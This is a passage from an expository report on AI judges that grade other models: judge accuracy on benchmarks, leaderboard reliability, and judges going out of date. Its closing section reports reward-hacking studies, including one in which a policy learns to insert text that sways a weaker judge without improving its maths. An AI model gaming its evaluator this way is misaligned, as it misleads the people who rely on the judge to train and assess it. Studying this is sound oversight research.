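| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −6.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | −1.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −4.4 |

GPT-5 mini scored Gemini three points above Kimi, while Omni-Judge scored Gemini more than three points below Kimi. Each score has a margin of error of only about one point, so two developers using different judges would each have been confident of the winner, and one developer would have been wrong.

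The difference between Omni-Judge's scores and GPT-5 mini's varied by model, above all on hard problems. On the hardest quarter, Omni-Judge scored Gemini 12 points lower than GPT-5 mini did, but Kimi 3.9 points higher. Uniform compression of the scores can't explain this, because the gap between the top and bottom models was wider with Omni-Judge (12.1 points) than with GPT-5 mini (10.6). One possible reason is that Omni-Judge had room for only 4,096 tokens, so a model that wrote long solutions might have lost marks for length alone.

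Similar totals can also hide a lot of disagreement between judges. GPT-5's two scores were about a point apart, yet the judges disagreed on 338 of its answers, or 8%. For the totals to be that close, Omni-Judge must have rejected roughly 190 answers that GPT-5 mini accepted and accepted roughly 150 that GPT-5 mini rejected. If the judges had disagreed at the same rates on Gemini's answers, Gemini would have scored about 87% with Omni-Judge, not 83%.

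Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements to see which judge was right. In 14 cases they found a fault in the dataset. With those cases excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it failed to tell whether two expressions were equal. For example, it rejected (3 + √93)/6 when the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6, which is the same number.

The 96.4% covers only answers on which the judges disagreed, and they agreed on 92% of GPT-5's answers. The sample suggests that Omni-Judge misjudged about 7% of the answers overall, plus any that both judges got wrong.

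The paper's title says that benchmarks saturate when the model gets smarter than the judge, but this experiment only partly supports that. GPT-5 mini is presumably weaker than GPT-5, yet it was rarely the judge at fault. Both judges had a reference answer, so neither had to solve the problems. Omni-Judge failed at the easier task of recognizing a correct answer in a different form. That is a good reason to replace it, but it doesn't show that a judge has to be as strong as the models it grades.

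A model's answer can also be more accurate than the answer key. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed four pairs, but GPT-5 correctly gave an infinite family, which includes 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to trust the key and marked the answer wrong. Omni-Judge accepted the answer, but for a bad reason.

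Among the problems the mathematician had set aside were 61 that originally came with a picture. For 28 of these, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information, but GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. On a leaderboard built from uncleaned data, those lost marks would look like a limit on GPT-5's ability.

### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard changed

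AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard were designed for open-ended requests, which mostly have no answer key. Both use a judge to compare each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline.

| Leaderboard | Date | Judge | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 2023 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | January 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (an early version) |
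| Arena-Hard v2 | 2025 | o3-mini by default in NVIDIA's software | o3-mini |

On the first AlpacaEval, GPT-4 beat the baseline 95.3% of the time, so a better model could score less than five points higher. The project's documentation, on PyPI's *AlpacaEval* page, says the developers changed the baseline to make the test harder and to reflect the state of the art. They gave other reasons for switching the judge to GPT-4 Turbo, which cost about half as much and was set up to report how strongly it preferred an answer instead of just naming a winner. They didn't say that models had surpassed the old judge.

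Even with a new baseline, scores still depended on the length of the answers. When the developers told GPT-4 Turbo to give as much detail as possible, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64%, and when they told it to be concise, the rate fell to 23%. In March 2024 they began correcting the scores statistically for length, which raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. They also had three models judge part of the leaderboard, and all three produced the same ranking. Two of the judges, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

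AlpacaEval seems to be dormant. Its code last changed on 27 December 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* notes that a "null model", an entry built to fool the judge, tops the leaderboard data. A high score can therefore mean that the judge has failed rather than that a model has reached the limit of the test.

Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, built Arena-Hard to separate strong models better. It picked 500 difficult requests from 200,000 that users had sent to its site, and had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. Among 20 leading models, it measured a "separability" of 87.4%, meaning that this share of model pairs had confidence intervals that didn't overlap. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena-Hard separates models three times as well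 as MT-Bench.

Arena also tried Claude 3 Opus as the judge, and it separated the models less well than GPT-4 Turbo did. Claude sometimes overlooked small errors, especially in code and maths, and tended to treat the ones it noticed as minor. It also preferred GPT-3.5 Turbo to one version of GPT-4. The weaker separation is what the arithmetic predicts for a judge with a low true negative rate, meaning one that often accepts wrong answers. But Arena considered Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo the two strongest models available, so Claude's leniency wasn't a sign that it had fallen far behind other models.

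Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset shows how hard it is to diagnose bunching from scores alone. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, both newer than the judge, scored highest, at 0.79 and 0.78 out of 1, so a judge can evidently still place newer models above older ones. The next three models, from three different developers, scored 0.716, 0.715 and 0.714. These scores are too far below 1 for a weak baseline to explain the bunching. The three models may have been equally good, or the judge may have been unable to tell them apart.

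Version 2 of Arena-Hard-Auto has 750 questions and a stronger baseline, o3-mini from January 2025, according to NeMo Skills, NVIDIA's software for running such tests. The software also uses o3-mini as the judge unless the user chooses another, so reported scores on the same questions can come from different judges. The *Arena-Hard-Auto* page from LMArena, now called Arena, shows no data updates since 1 May 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than o3-mini and would probably beat it nearly every time, so the leaderboard would again need a new baseline.

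Arena still updates its live leaderboards, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists new models added in October 2026. That month, Arena also began using an AI judge to decide when a failed computer command was an agent's own fault, because its earlier, simple rules sometimes got this wrong. An AI judge can therefore improve a leaderboard when the alternative is a set of crude rules.

### A leaderboard that kept its broad order

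Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseClawBench*, offer some evidence that a leaderboard can still work when the judge is weaker than the top models. They collected tasks that employees of an AI start-up had given to an AI agent, such as writing a report or repairing a spreadsheet. They ran 120 of these tasks on 32 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main judge. The best combination used GPT-5.5 and scored 0.663 out of 1, so the scores had plenty of room to rise.

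Sonnet was also on the leaderboard. On the full set of 852 tasks, it scored GPT-5.5 at 0.766 and itself at 0.749, so by its own verdicts it was judging a slightly stronger model.

When Zhong and colleagues had other models judge the same work, the less capable judges gave higher scores. The capable judges kept the broad order, with strong systems near the top and weak ones near the bottom. The order changed most in the middle of the table, as one would expect whatever the judge if many systems there are nearly equal. Zhong and colleagues conclude that scores from different judges don't belong on the same leaderboard, since a model could rise because a more generous judge marked it.

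The finding about order covers only capable judges, so it provides little evidence about a judge that is far behind. Agreement between judges also doesn't show that either is accurate. On visual work such as slides and web pages, GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of 0.87 with Sonnet's. But when people scored 24 such pieces, the rank correlation between their scores and Sonnet's was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few pieces. On 24 pieces of text, that correlation was 0.79.

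### How small a difference one judge can detect

Even a good judge has its own preferences. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured how much these preferences matter by having nine judges score, from 0 to 5, the answers of 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts).

If one judge likes model A more than other judges do, it will probably like A's answers to new questions too. A longer test averages out the luck of which questions are in it, but it doesn't average out this preference. With a single judge and an unlimited number of questions, reliability therefore approaches

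V / (V + W),

where V is how much the systems' scores vary overall and W is how much the judges differ in their views of particular systems (both measured as variances). A reliability of 1 would mean that it makes no difference which judge scores the systems, and researchers often treat 0.8 as good enough.

The limit depends on which judges a developer might choose. Six of the nine judges were current models. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an old model, and a duplicate of one of the six from a different provider.

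| Questions | Limit with one of the six current judges | Limit with one of all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen because systems answer them differently | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A single current judge can therefore be very reliable if the questions are good. Including weak and old judges lowers the limit for every set of questions, which supports replacing judges as they age. The judge's instructions also affect the limit. On MT-Bench, Anand raised it from 0.62 to 0.80 on matched data by replacing the general scoring instructions with the benchmark's own, which include reference answers for some questions.

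Pairwise judging did better still, with a limit of 0.99 in a smaller test of 11 systems and four judges, because the judges seldom disagreed about which systems were better. But many published improvements are too small for even this method to detect. Anand collected 53 win-rate improvements from research papers, with a median of 7 points. With one judge, the smallest detectable difference was about 10 points at the usual test lengths, and 37 of the 53 improvements fell below it. With two judges, 27 were still too small to detect.

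Anand attributes this to the small size of the improvements and the few hundred questions in a typical test. But by the paper's estimates, the smallest detectable difference would be about 9 points even with unlimited questions, so adding a second judge would help more than adding questions. An improvement below the threshold may still be real. The 53 papers used other judges, baselines and questions, so Anand's threshold is only a rough guide to theirs.

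The best models are the hardest to compare because they are so close. Among ten leading models, Anand found that differences between systems accounted for only 2.8% of the variation in scores on MT-Bench, but 15.7% on Arena-Hard. With one judge, two neighbouring systems in the top ten came out in the wrong order 45–49% of the time, and using three judges barely helped. So the order at the top can be close to random even if no model has passed its judge.

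A reliable ranking can still be wrong, because judges may all make the same mistake. Anand also analysed data in which experts had rated summaries by 16 systems. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. But on average only 23–32% of the experts' top three systems appeared in the judges' top three, compared with 19% expected from guessing. Adding judges and articles didn't raise this share.

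### What a leaderboard should publish

The most useful figures are the judge's true positive and true negative rates on answers by the leading models, measured separately for each model. Suppose the top model scores 94%. If the judge accepts 95% of that model's right answers, even a perfect model might score only 95%, so the top score has little room to rise. If the judge accepts 99.9% of them, the missing six points are nearly all the model's errors. Rates measured on an older or weaker model are not a reliable substitute, since Omni-Judge evidently graded Gemini and Kimi very differently.

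Measuring these rates takes expert labels, but a quicker check is to look at the answers the judge rejected. In the example that opens this section, the judge rejects 85 of 1,000 answers by the model that is right 90% of the time, and 45 of the 85 are right. An expert who checked those 85 would quickly see that the judge's mistaken rejections are lowering the score. If nearly all 85 were wrong, the model's own errors would be what limits the score. The expert should also check some of the accepted answers, because 60 of the 915 are wrong and inflate the score. Finding those takes more work, particularly if the errors are subtle.

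Where there is no answer key, a leaderboard can publish the models' answers and the verdicts, so anyone can judge the answers again with a newer model. If a better judge separates the leaders' scores, the old one probably missed differences between them, though experts should still label some of the pairs the judges disagree on. If the scores stay close, the leaders may be equally good, or both judges may miss the same errors. A leaderboard with a fixed baseline should also compare its leading models directly with each other, in case their scores are close only because the baseline has become too easy to beat.

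A leaderboard's margins of error need to account for the choice of judge. Anand found that the usual method, which accounts only for random variation in the choice of questions, makes the margins 1.3 to 2.8 times too small. Whenever the judge changes, leaderboard operators should also rescore the old models with the new judge, so that the judge's effect on scores isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

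Anand examined 227 papers that used an AI judge to compare systems. Of these, 91% named the judge, but only 39% gave its exact version and only 46% reported any measure of uncertainty.

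## Whether judges keep pace from one model generation to the next

A test built from a fixed set of answers can't show whether newer judges keep pace with newer models, because it measures only the judges' improvement.

The invented figures below show how such a test can mislead. Each is the share of pairs in which a judge picks the right answer over a wrong one.

| Judge from | Answers from 2024 | Answers from 2025 | Answers from 2026 |
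|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 65% | 58% | 54% |
| 2025 | 80% | 65% | 58% |
| 2026 | 95% | 80% | 65% |

The judges are getting much better without catching up to the models they judge. On a test made from 2024 answers, their scores rise from 65% to 95% in two years. But each year's judge scores only 65% on answers from its own year, and the previous year's judge always scores 58% on those answers.

### Rising scores on old answers

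*JudgeBench* is a test of this kind. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, wrote all the answers in the benchmark's main set of 350 pairs. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 judges on JudgeBench, MT-Bench and RewardBench, and collected about 541,000 verdicts in total. The table shows nine of the judges.

| Judge | Released | Right on *JudgeBench* | Agreement with experts on MT-Bench |
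|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 66.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 66.4% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 83.8% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 75.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 81.7% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 96.4% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 81.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 69.6% | 78.8% |

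The best judges of 2024 got about two in three *JudgeBench* pairs right, and the best of early 2026 got about 19 in 20. (These scores count one verdict per pair, so they are higher than those *JudgeBench* reported, which took both orders of the responses into account.) Scores on MT-Bench have hardly improved, but its ground truth comes from experts who often disagreed with each other, so even a perfect judge of correctness might not score much higher.

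A newer model is not necessarily a good judge. GPT-5.4-mini scored only three points higher than GPT-4o, a difference within the margin of error for 350 pairs. But to compare the judges on equal terms, Norman and colleagues turned off or limited reasoning in most of the models that have it, so some newer models probably judge better in normal use.

The improvement at the top is large, but it corresponds to the first column of the invented table. Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost two years newer than the model whose answers it judged. It also missed only about 13 pairs, so *JudgeBench* has little room left to measure progress by later judges. The pairs have been public since 2024, so some of the newer models may have seen them in training.

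Norman and colleagues also showed 17 of the judges each pair in both orders and counted how often the verdict changed. On *JudgeBench*, one answer in each pair is always right, so if the two verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong.

| Judge | Verdict changed on MT-Bench | Verdict changed on *JudgeBench* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 22.7% |
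| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% |

Thirteen of the 17 judges changed their verdicts more often on *JudgeBench*, which has the harder items. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdicts so often that at least 19% of them must have been wrong. The other four judges changed theirs less often. All four were released in February or March 2026, but so was GLM-5, whose rate of changed verdicts more than doubled.

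Repeating a verdict isn't evidence of ability either. Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when it saw a *JudgeBench* pair again in the same order, but it changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the order was reversed. It picked the right answer only 64.5% of the time.

### Harder versions of the test

JudgeBench-Pro is a harder variant of *JudgeBench*, with 1,178 pairs that include features meant to mislead a judge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, ran seven judges on both tests. The table shows how often each judge was right in both orders. The JudgeBench-Pro column is calculated from the drops the paper reported.

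| Judge | *JudgeBench* | JudgeBench-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 63.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 51.1% | 11.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.8% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.7% | 7.5% |

The judges rank in the same order on both tests, but the gaps between them change greatly. Haiku 4.5 came out about half a year after Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 51 points, more than any other judge. Four of the seven judges scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the added features must have led them to the wrong answer.

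A good score on the original test therefore doesn't mean a judge is hard to mislead. But JudgeBench-Pro is harder because of how it presents the answers. The answers don't come from newer models, so the benchmark can't show whether judges keep pace with those models.

Li and colleagues built a benchmark that provides more relevant evidence. GPT-4o expanded the correct answers to 2,092 questions into short explanations, then wrote a flawed version of each with one planted error. Most judges scored above 90% on most measures. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, plant the errors in a comparison sample. The judges were up to 40 points less accurate on Claude's errors, even though the two sets were rated similarly subtle.

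This fits the idea that stronger models' errors are harder to spot. However, the comparison has only one model from each generation, and the two come from different companies, so the cause could be something else about how Claude writes. The models also planted these errors on request, and mistakes a model makes while trying to be right may be easier or harder to find.

Judges also don't improve equally at finding every kind of error. On 139 pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had made harder, Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge overall, scoring 76.3% to Llama 3.3 70B's 68.3%. But on the 30 pairs where the flaw was a missing qualification, Sonnet 4.5 was right 36.7% of the time and Llama 56.7%. The exact figures mean little with so few pairs, but a judge's overall score can still rise while it stays poor at finding a kind of error that matters to the developer.

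### How quickly a trained judge goes out of date

A specially trained judge may go out of date faster than an ordinary model, because it learned from the answers of particular models. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained judges on answers from one group of models and evaluated them on answers from another.

They divided nine models into two groups by solve rate on olympiad-style maths problems. The weaker group solved 17–26% and the stronger group 42–50%. The stronger models were mostly newer, but all nine came out within a year of each other, between June 2024 and March 2025.

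Each training example was a question with one right and one wrong answer by the same model. GPT-4o wrote sample verdicts with explanations, and an answer key showed which verdicts were correct. The researchers then trained three base models with three recipes:

- **Imitation** (supervised fine-tuning): the judge learns to reproduce the correct verdicts and their explanations.
- **Preference** (direct preference optimization): the judge sees a correct and an incorrect verdict on the same pair, and learns to make the correct one more likely.
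- **Both**: the judge trains on the two objectives together.

Two of the base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, were truly weaker judges. Before training, they solved 23% and 26% of the maths problems, about half as many as the stronger group. Mistral 24B solved 42%.

The table shows the maths results on questions that weren't in the training data. Each score is the percentage of pairs the judge got right in both orders.

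| Base model | Recipe | Old judge, weaker models' answers | Old judge, stronger models' answers | Retrained judge, stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 46.1 | 41.9 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Preference | 39.4 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral 8B | Imitation | 45.9 | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| Ministral 8B | Preference | 56.4 | 54.9 | 59.2 |
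| Ministral 8B | Both | 56.7 | 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral 24B | Imitation | 47.5 | 46.6 | 47.7 |
| Mistral 24B | Preference | 68.6 | 65.4 | 69.7 |
| Mistral 24B | Both | 71.4 | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Every old judge was less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 fields, the researchers trained only Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B, and accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.8 points. The smallest losses could be due to chance, but accuracy fell in all 15 results across the two datasets. Both groups of models answered the same questions, so harder questions can't explain the drop.

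Outdated training is only part of the cause, because the base models also did worse on the stronger models' maths answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, before any training as judges. That fits the selection argument. But after training on the stronger models' answers, eight of the nine judges scored higher on those answers than on the weaker models' answers. For example, Mistral 24B, trained with both objectives, scored 71.1 on the stronger models and 68.5 on the weaker ones. So a small judge could catch these errors once it had been trained on examples of them.

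Retraining recovered most or all of the lost accuracy. In 12 of the 15 cases, the retrained judge was at least as accurate on the stronger models' answers as the old judge had been on the weaker models' answers, although both started from the same base model. The retrained judges also lost little accuracy on the weaker models' answers. In maths, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 2.1.

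This is the best evidence here that judges can keep pace, but the developer needs ground truth for the new models' answers and a teacher that can explain the right verdict. Singh and colleagues dropped any pair on which GPT-4o never gave the right verdict. With much stronger policies, those may be the pairs a new judge needs to learn from.

#### Updating a judge instead of starting again

It would be cheaper to give an existing judge some extra training on new answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with the preference recipe on maths, adding about 1,000 training steps to the 2,800 the old judge had already had. They describe the result as a more balanced adaptation, but the scores on the stronger models' answers are disappointing:

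| Base model | Gain from extra training | Gain from retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 points | 7.0 points |
| Ministral 8B | 0.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Mistral 24B | 0.7 points | 4.4 points |

For all three judges, the difference between their scores on the two groups of answers shrank, but for Ministral 8B and Mistral 24B this was mostly because they got worse on the weaker models' answers. A judge can look more robust to new models by losing accuracy on old ones. The retrained judges also had more training steps on the new answers, so a longer update might have closed some of the gap.

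New questions often lowered judges' scores more than new answers did. Mistral 24B, trained with both objectives on the stronger models' answers, scored 81.3 on new answers to questions from its training data and 71.1 on questions that weren't in that data. New models tend to come with new benchmarks, so a judge in use may score lower for both reasons at once.

### Predicting how good the next models are

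*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* follows judges and policies over several half-year periods. It examines whether a benchmark is still useful once the leading models solve nearly all of it, and whether the way a model solves easy problems predicts how well it would do on hard ones.

The researchers took problems that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and collected correct solutions from those models and from the next half-year's models. One of the three older models served as the judge. It saw two correct solutions at a time and had to pick the one from the more capable model. They measured the models' ability separately, on harder problems that the judge never saw.

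To turn the judge's verdicts into predictions, the researchers first had it compare older models of known ability. Suppose it prefers the stronger of two older models 73% of the time when they are one unit of ability apart, and 88% when they are two units apart. If it then prefers a new model to an older one 88% of the time, the new model is probably about two units stronger. This works even if the judge is sometimes wrong, as long as its preferences depend on ability in the same way for new models as for old ones.

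For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the predictions had a mean squared error of 0.26, which means they typically missed by about half a unit. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older models had an error of 1.37, or a typical miss of about 1.2 units. By comparison, the science abilities of the late-2025 models ranged from 0.10 to 1.55. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress, but other methods improved on it by much less. Having the judge score each solution separately gave an error of 1.01, and predicting from features such as length gave 0.86.

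The prediction error didn't grow as new models outperformed the best older one by wider margins, which is the most encouraging result for a weaker judge. The method also worked on six closed models in coding, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, even though the judge couldn't see their reasoning. However, the method depended on having strong older models for comparison. Removing them from the calibration hurt the predictions much more than removing weak ones did.

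These results don't show that a judge can check whether a stronger model's answer is right. The judge saw only correct solutions, and the researchers had calibrated its preferences on models of known ability.

A judge can identify the stronger of two models with little checking, as an example in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* shows. Kimi K2 Thinking compared two correct solutions to a physics problem, a short one by gpt-oss-20b and a longer one by the much stronger GLM-5.2. It correctly picked GLM-5.2 as the stronger model whichever solution came first, and praised its step-by-step derivation. But that derivation gave the sum of the squares of +1 and −1 as 1 instead of 2. The judge missed this error in both comparisons, and again when it scored the solution by itself. A preference for thorough derivations was enough to identify the better model, but it would be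 a poor way to tell whether a derivation is right.

### Gradual progress and a change in kind

The same method failed badly in early 2025, when the first reasoning models that showed their reasoning entered the comparison. In maths, judges from late 2024 underrated all five of these models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The best maths model in the study improved by about as much, 2.4 units, between late 2024 and late 2025. The mean squared error was 6.20 for these five models and 0.24 for the three models of early 2025 that didn't reason at length.

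A new model may work the way older models did but make fewer mistakes, or it may work differently, so that its answers look different and the signs a judge relied on no longer mean the same thing. An older chat model that tried three approaches and kept doubting itself was probably lost, whereas a reasoning model often works that way and gets the right answer. This may be what misled the judges, but the researchers didn't establish the cause. Removing the reasoning from the solutions roughly halved the error, to 3.37, though with so few models the reduction could be due to chance. Since much of the error remained, the unfamiliar text can't have been the only problem.

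The reasoning models were also much better at maths, but the change in how models worked seems to have contributed more to the judges' failure than the size of the capability gap. By the study's ability estimates, the two weakest of the five reasoning models, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-32B, were only about 0.8 units ahead of the best model of late 2024. Some later models were equally far ahead of their predecessors, and the method handled those gaps well. This isn't conclusive, because there were only five reasoning models, all from one half-year.

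The failure was temporary. By late 2025, the judges and the older models used for calibration were mostly reasoning models themselves, and the maths error had fallen to 0.27. The failure also varied by subject. In science, the judges from late 2024 still beat the baseline on models from early 2025. Judges may therefore be least reliable just after a new kind of model appears, which is when people most want to know how good the new models are.

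Predictions also failed without any such change. The study covers five half-years in both maths and science, and in four of those ten cases the judge did no better than the baseline:

| Subject and period | Judge's squared error | Baseline's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, early 2024 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Science, late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Maths, early 2025 | 3.97 | 3.41 |
| Maths, early 2026 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

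In maths in early 2026, the predictions got worse as the judge compared more solutions, which suggests a consistent bias rather than bad luck. Judging did beat the baseline in coding and cybersecurity in both half-years with data.

Developers may be able to notice that a new model's answers differ in kind from earlier ones before they know how the difference affects the judge. In early 2025, the method that used features such as length had a squared error of 578 in maths, presumably because the new solutions were far outside the range it had learned from. That error made the method useless for prediction, but such features are easy to measure. If a new model's answers are much longer than any the judge was validated on, or have a different structure, developers have good reason to collect new ground-truth labels before trusting the judge's scores.

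### What a proper time series would need

To find out whether judges keep pace, researchers would have to replace the invented figures in the table with real ones, by testing each generation's judges on answers from their own generation and from the generations before and after. Judges keep pace if their accuracy on their own generation's answers holds steady or rises from one generation to the next. For leaderboards and training, where the judge is often a generation older than the model it judges, its accuracy on the newer model's answers matters more.

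Choosing the questions is the hardest part. If they change each year, judges' accuracy could fall because the new questions are harder, but reusing the same ones would eventually leave no errors to judge, because the strongest models would answer them all correctly. Singh and colleagues could use Llama 3.3 70B's answers to only 34% of the MMLU-Pro questions, because on each of the others its 20 attempts were either all right or all wrong. A workable compromise is to compare neighbouring generations on questions that both sometimes get wrong, then use harder questions for the next pair.

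The test would also have to be larger than *JudgeBench*. If a judge is right about 60% of the time, a comparison between two sets of 350 pairs has a margin of error of about seven points, which is larger than any loss from newer answers in the shelf-life study. With 2,500 pairs in each set, as in that study, the margin is just under three points.

Each generation should include models from several companies, so that one company's style isn't mistaken for a difference between generations. Researchers should also test judges with reasoning switched on, since that is how people are likely to use the best ones. They also need to keep the old judges available. Norman and colleagues warn that companies sometimes change hosted models without announcing it, which could make an old judge seem to improve or decline. Models with downloadable weights avoid this problem, because researchers can run the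 same version years later.

Finally, the series would have to cover at least one point at which models started working in a new way. Steady accuracy over several years of gradual progress would be weak evidence of how accurate judges will be after the next such change.

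## Training a model against a judge it outgrows

A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than on a benchmark because they can multiply. Suppose a policy gives one kind of wrong answer once in 200 attempts, and the judge always accepts it. On a benchmark, this adds half a percentage point to the policy's score. In training, each of those answers earns a full reward, so the policy gives more of them, and the mistake may end up affecting most of the judge's verdicts.

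### How a rare mistake spreads

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning, compares the policy's attempts at the same problem, favours those that earn more than the average, and gives more weight to unusual rewards. If the judge accepts only one of eight attempts, that attempt gets a weight of about 2.5 in the update. If the judge accepts seven, each gets 0.35. An accepted wrong answer therefore has the most influence on hard problems, where nearly all the other attempts fail.

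In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested which of a judge's weaknesses a policy exploits first. They trained a small model on maths problems and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept even when shown the correct answer. They predicted which kinds the policy would exploit first by multiplying how often it gives each kind by how often the judge accepts it. With 256 attempts per training step, a kind that makes up 4% of attempts and fools the judge half the time earns about five rewards per step. A kind that makes up 0.3% earns fewer than one, even if it fools the judge 95% of the time.

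The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, each time through the predicted weakness. The weakness that the judge accepted most often appeared first in only six of those runs. All 12 used hard problems, which the model had originally solved in one or two of eight attempts.

A more accurate judge wasn't necessarily safer. One judge scored 97.9% on a fixed test but failed in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the model it came from scored 93.3% and failed in one of three. The policy almost never gave these worthless answers on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to give some. Their experiment therefore shows which exploit spreads, but not how often one would appear without being taught.

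### Random mistakes and mistakes a policy can learn

A model can still improve when many of the judge's verdicts are wrong, if the errors are random. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the model keeps improving as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The difference between those two acceptance rates sets how fast the model learns, and it is the same quantity that shrinks the gaps between scores on a leaderboard. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. The model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

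Mistakes are much more dangerous when they depend on how an answer is written, because the policy can learn to cause them. In another experiment in the same review, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker.

A judge's average error rates can hide this danger. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers, 30% of ordinary wrong answers and 97% of wrong answers written in a certain persuasive style. If that style is rare, the judge looks reliable. But the judge accepts wrong answers in that style more often than right answers, so training moves the policy towards the style. Once about 90% of wrong answers use it, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

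*Checking the Checkers* also cites a study of training on medical questions, where judges checked answers against lists of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

### A policy that overtakes its judge

In August 2026, Brown-Cohen and Kenton, with colleagues at Google DeepMind, published the most direct test of what happens when a policy becomes stronger than its judge. The judge was a fixed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the policy was a larger model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge solved about 66% of the competition maths problems. The policy started slightly lower but soon overtook it.

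The judge read each solution without an answer key and decided eight times whether the final answer was correct. The policy's reward was the share of verdicts that called the answer correct. In a second set of runs, a critic argued to the judge that the solution was wrong, and its reward was the share of verdicts that called the answer incorrect. The same model learned to write both the solutions and the criticisms. In a further run, the researchers used the true answers to reward the policy, to see how much it could improve with perfect verdicts.

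Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell. The policy's accuracy on new problems rose at first, then declined.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Stays close to the peak for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

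The policy trained without a critic had learned to include text that influenced the verdict without improving the solution. One such trick appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. The judge also became less careful. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the policy's reasoning.

Training on only a fifth of the problems made all this happen faster. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that fooling the judge generalizes more easily than maths, because the same trick may work on every problem, while a mathematical method helps with only some.

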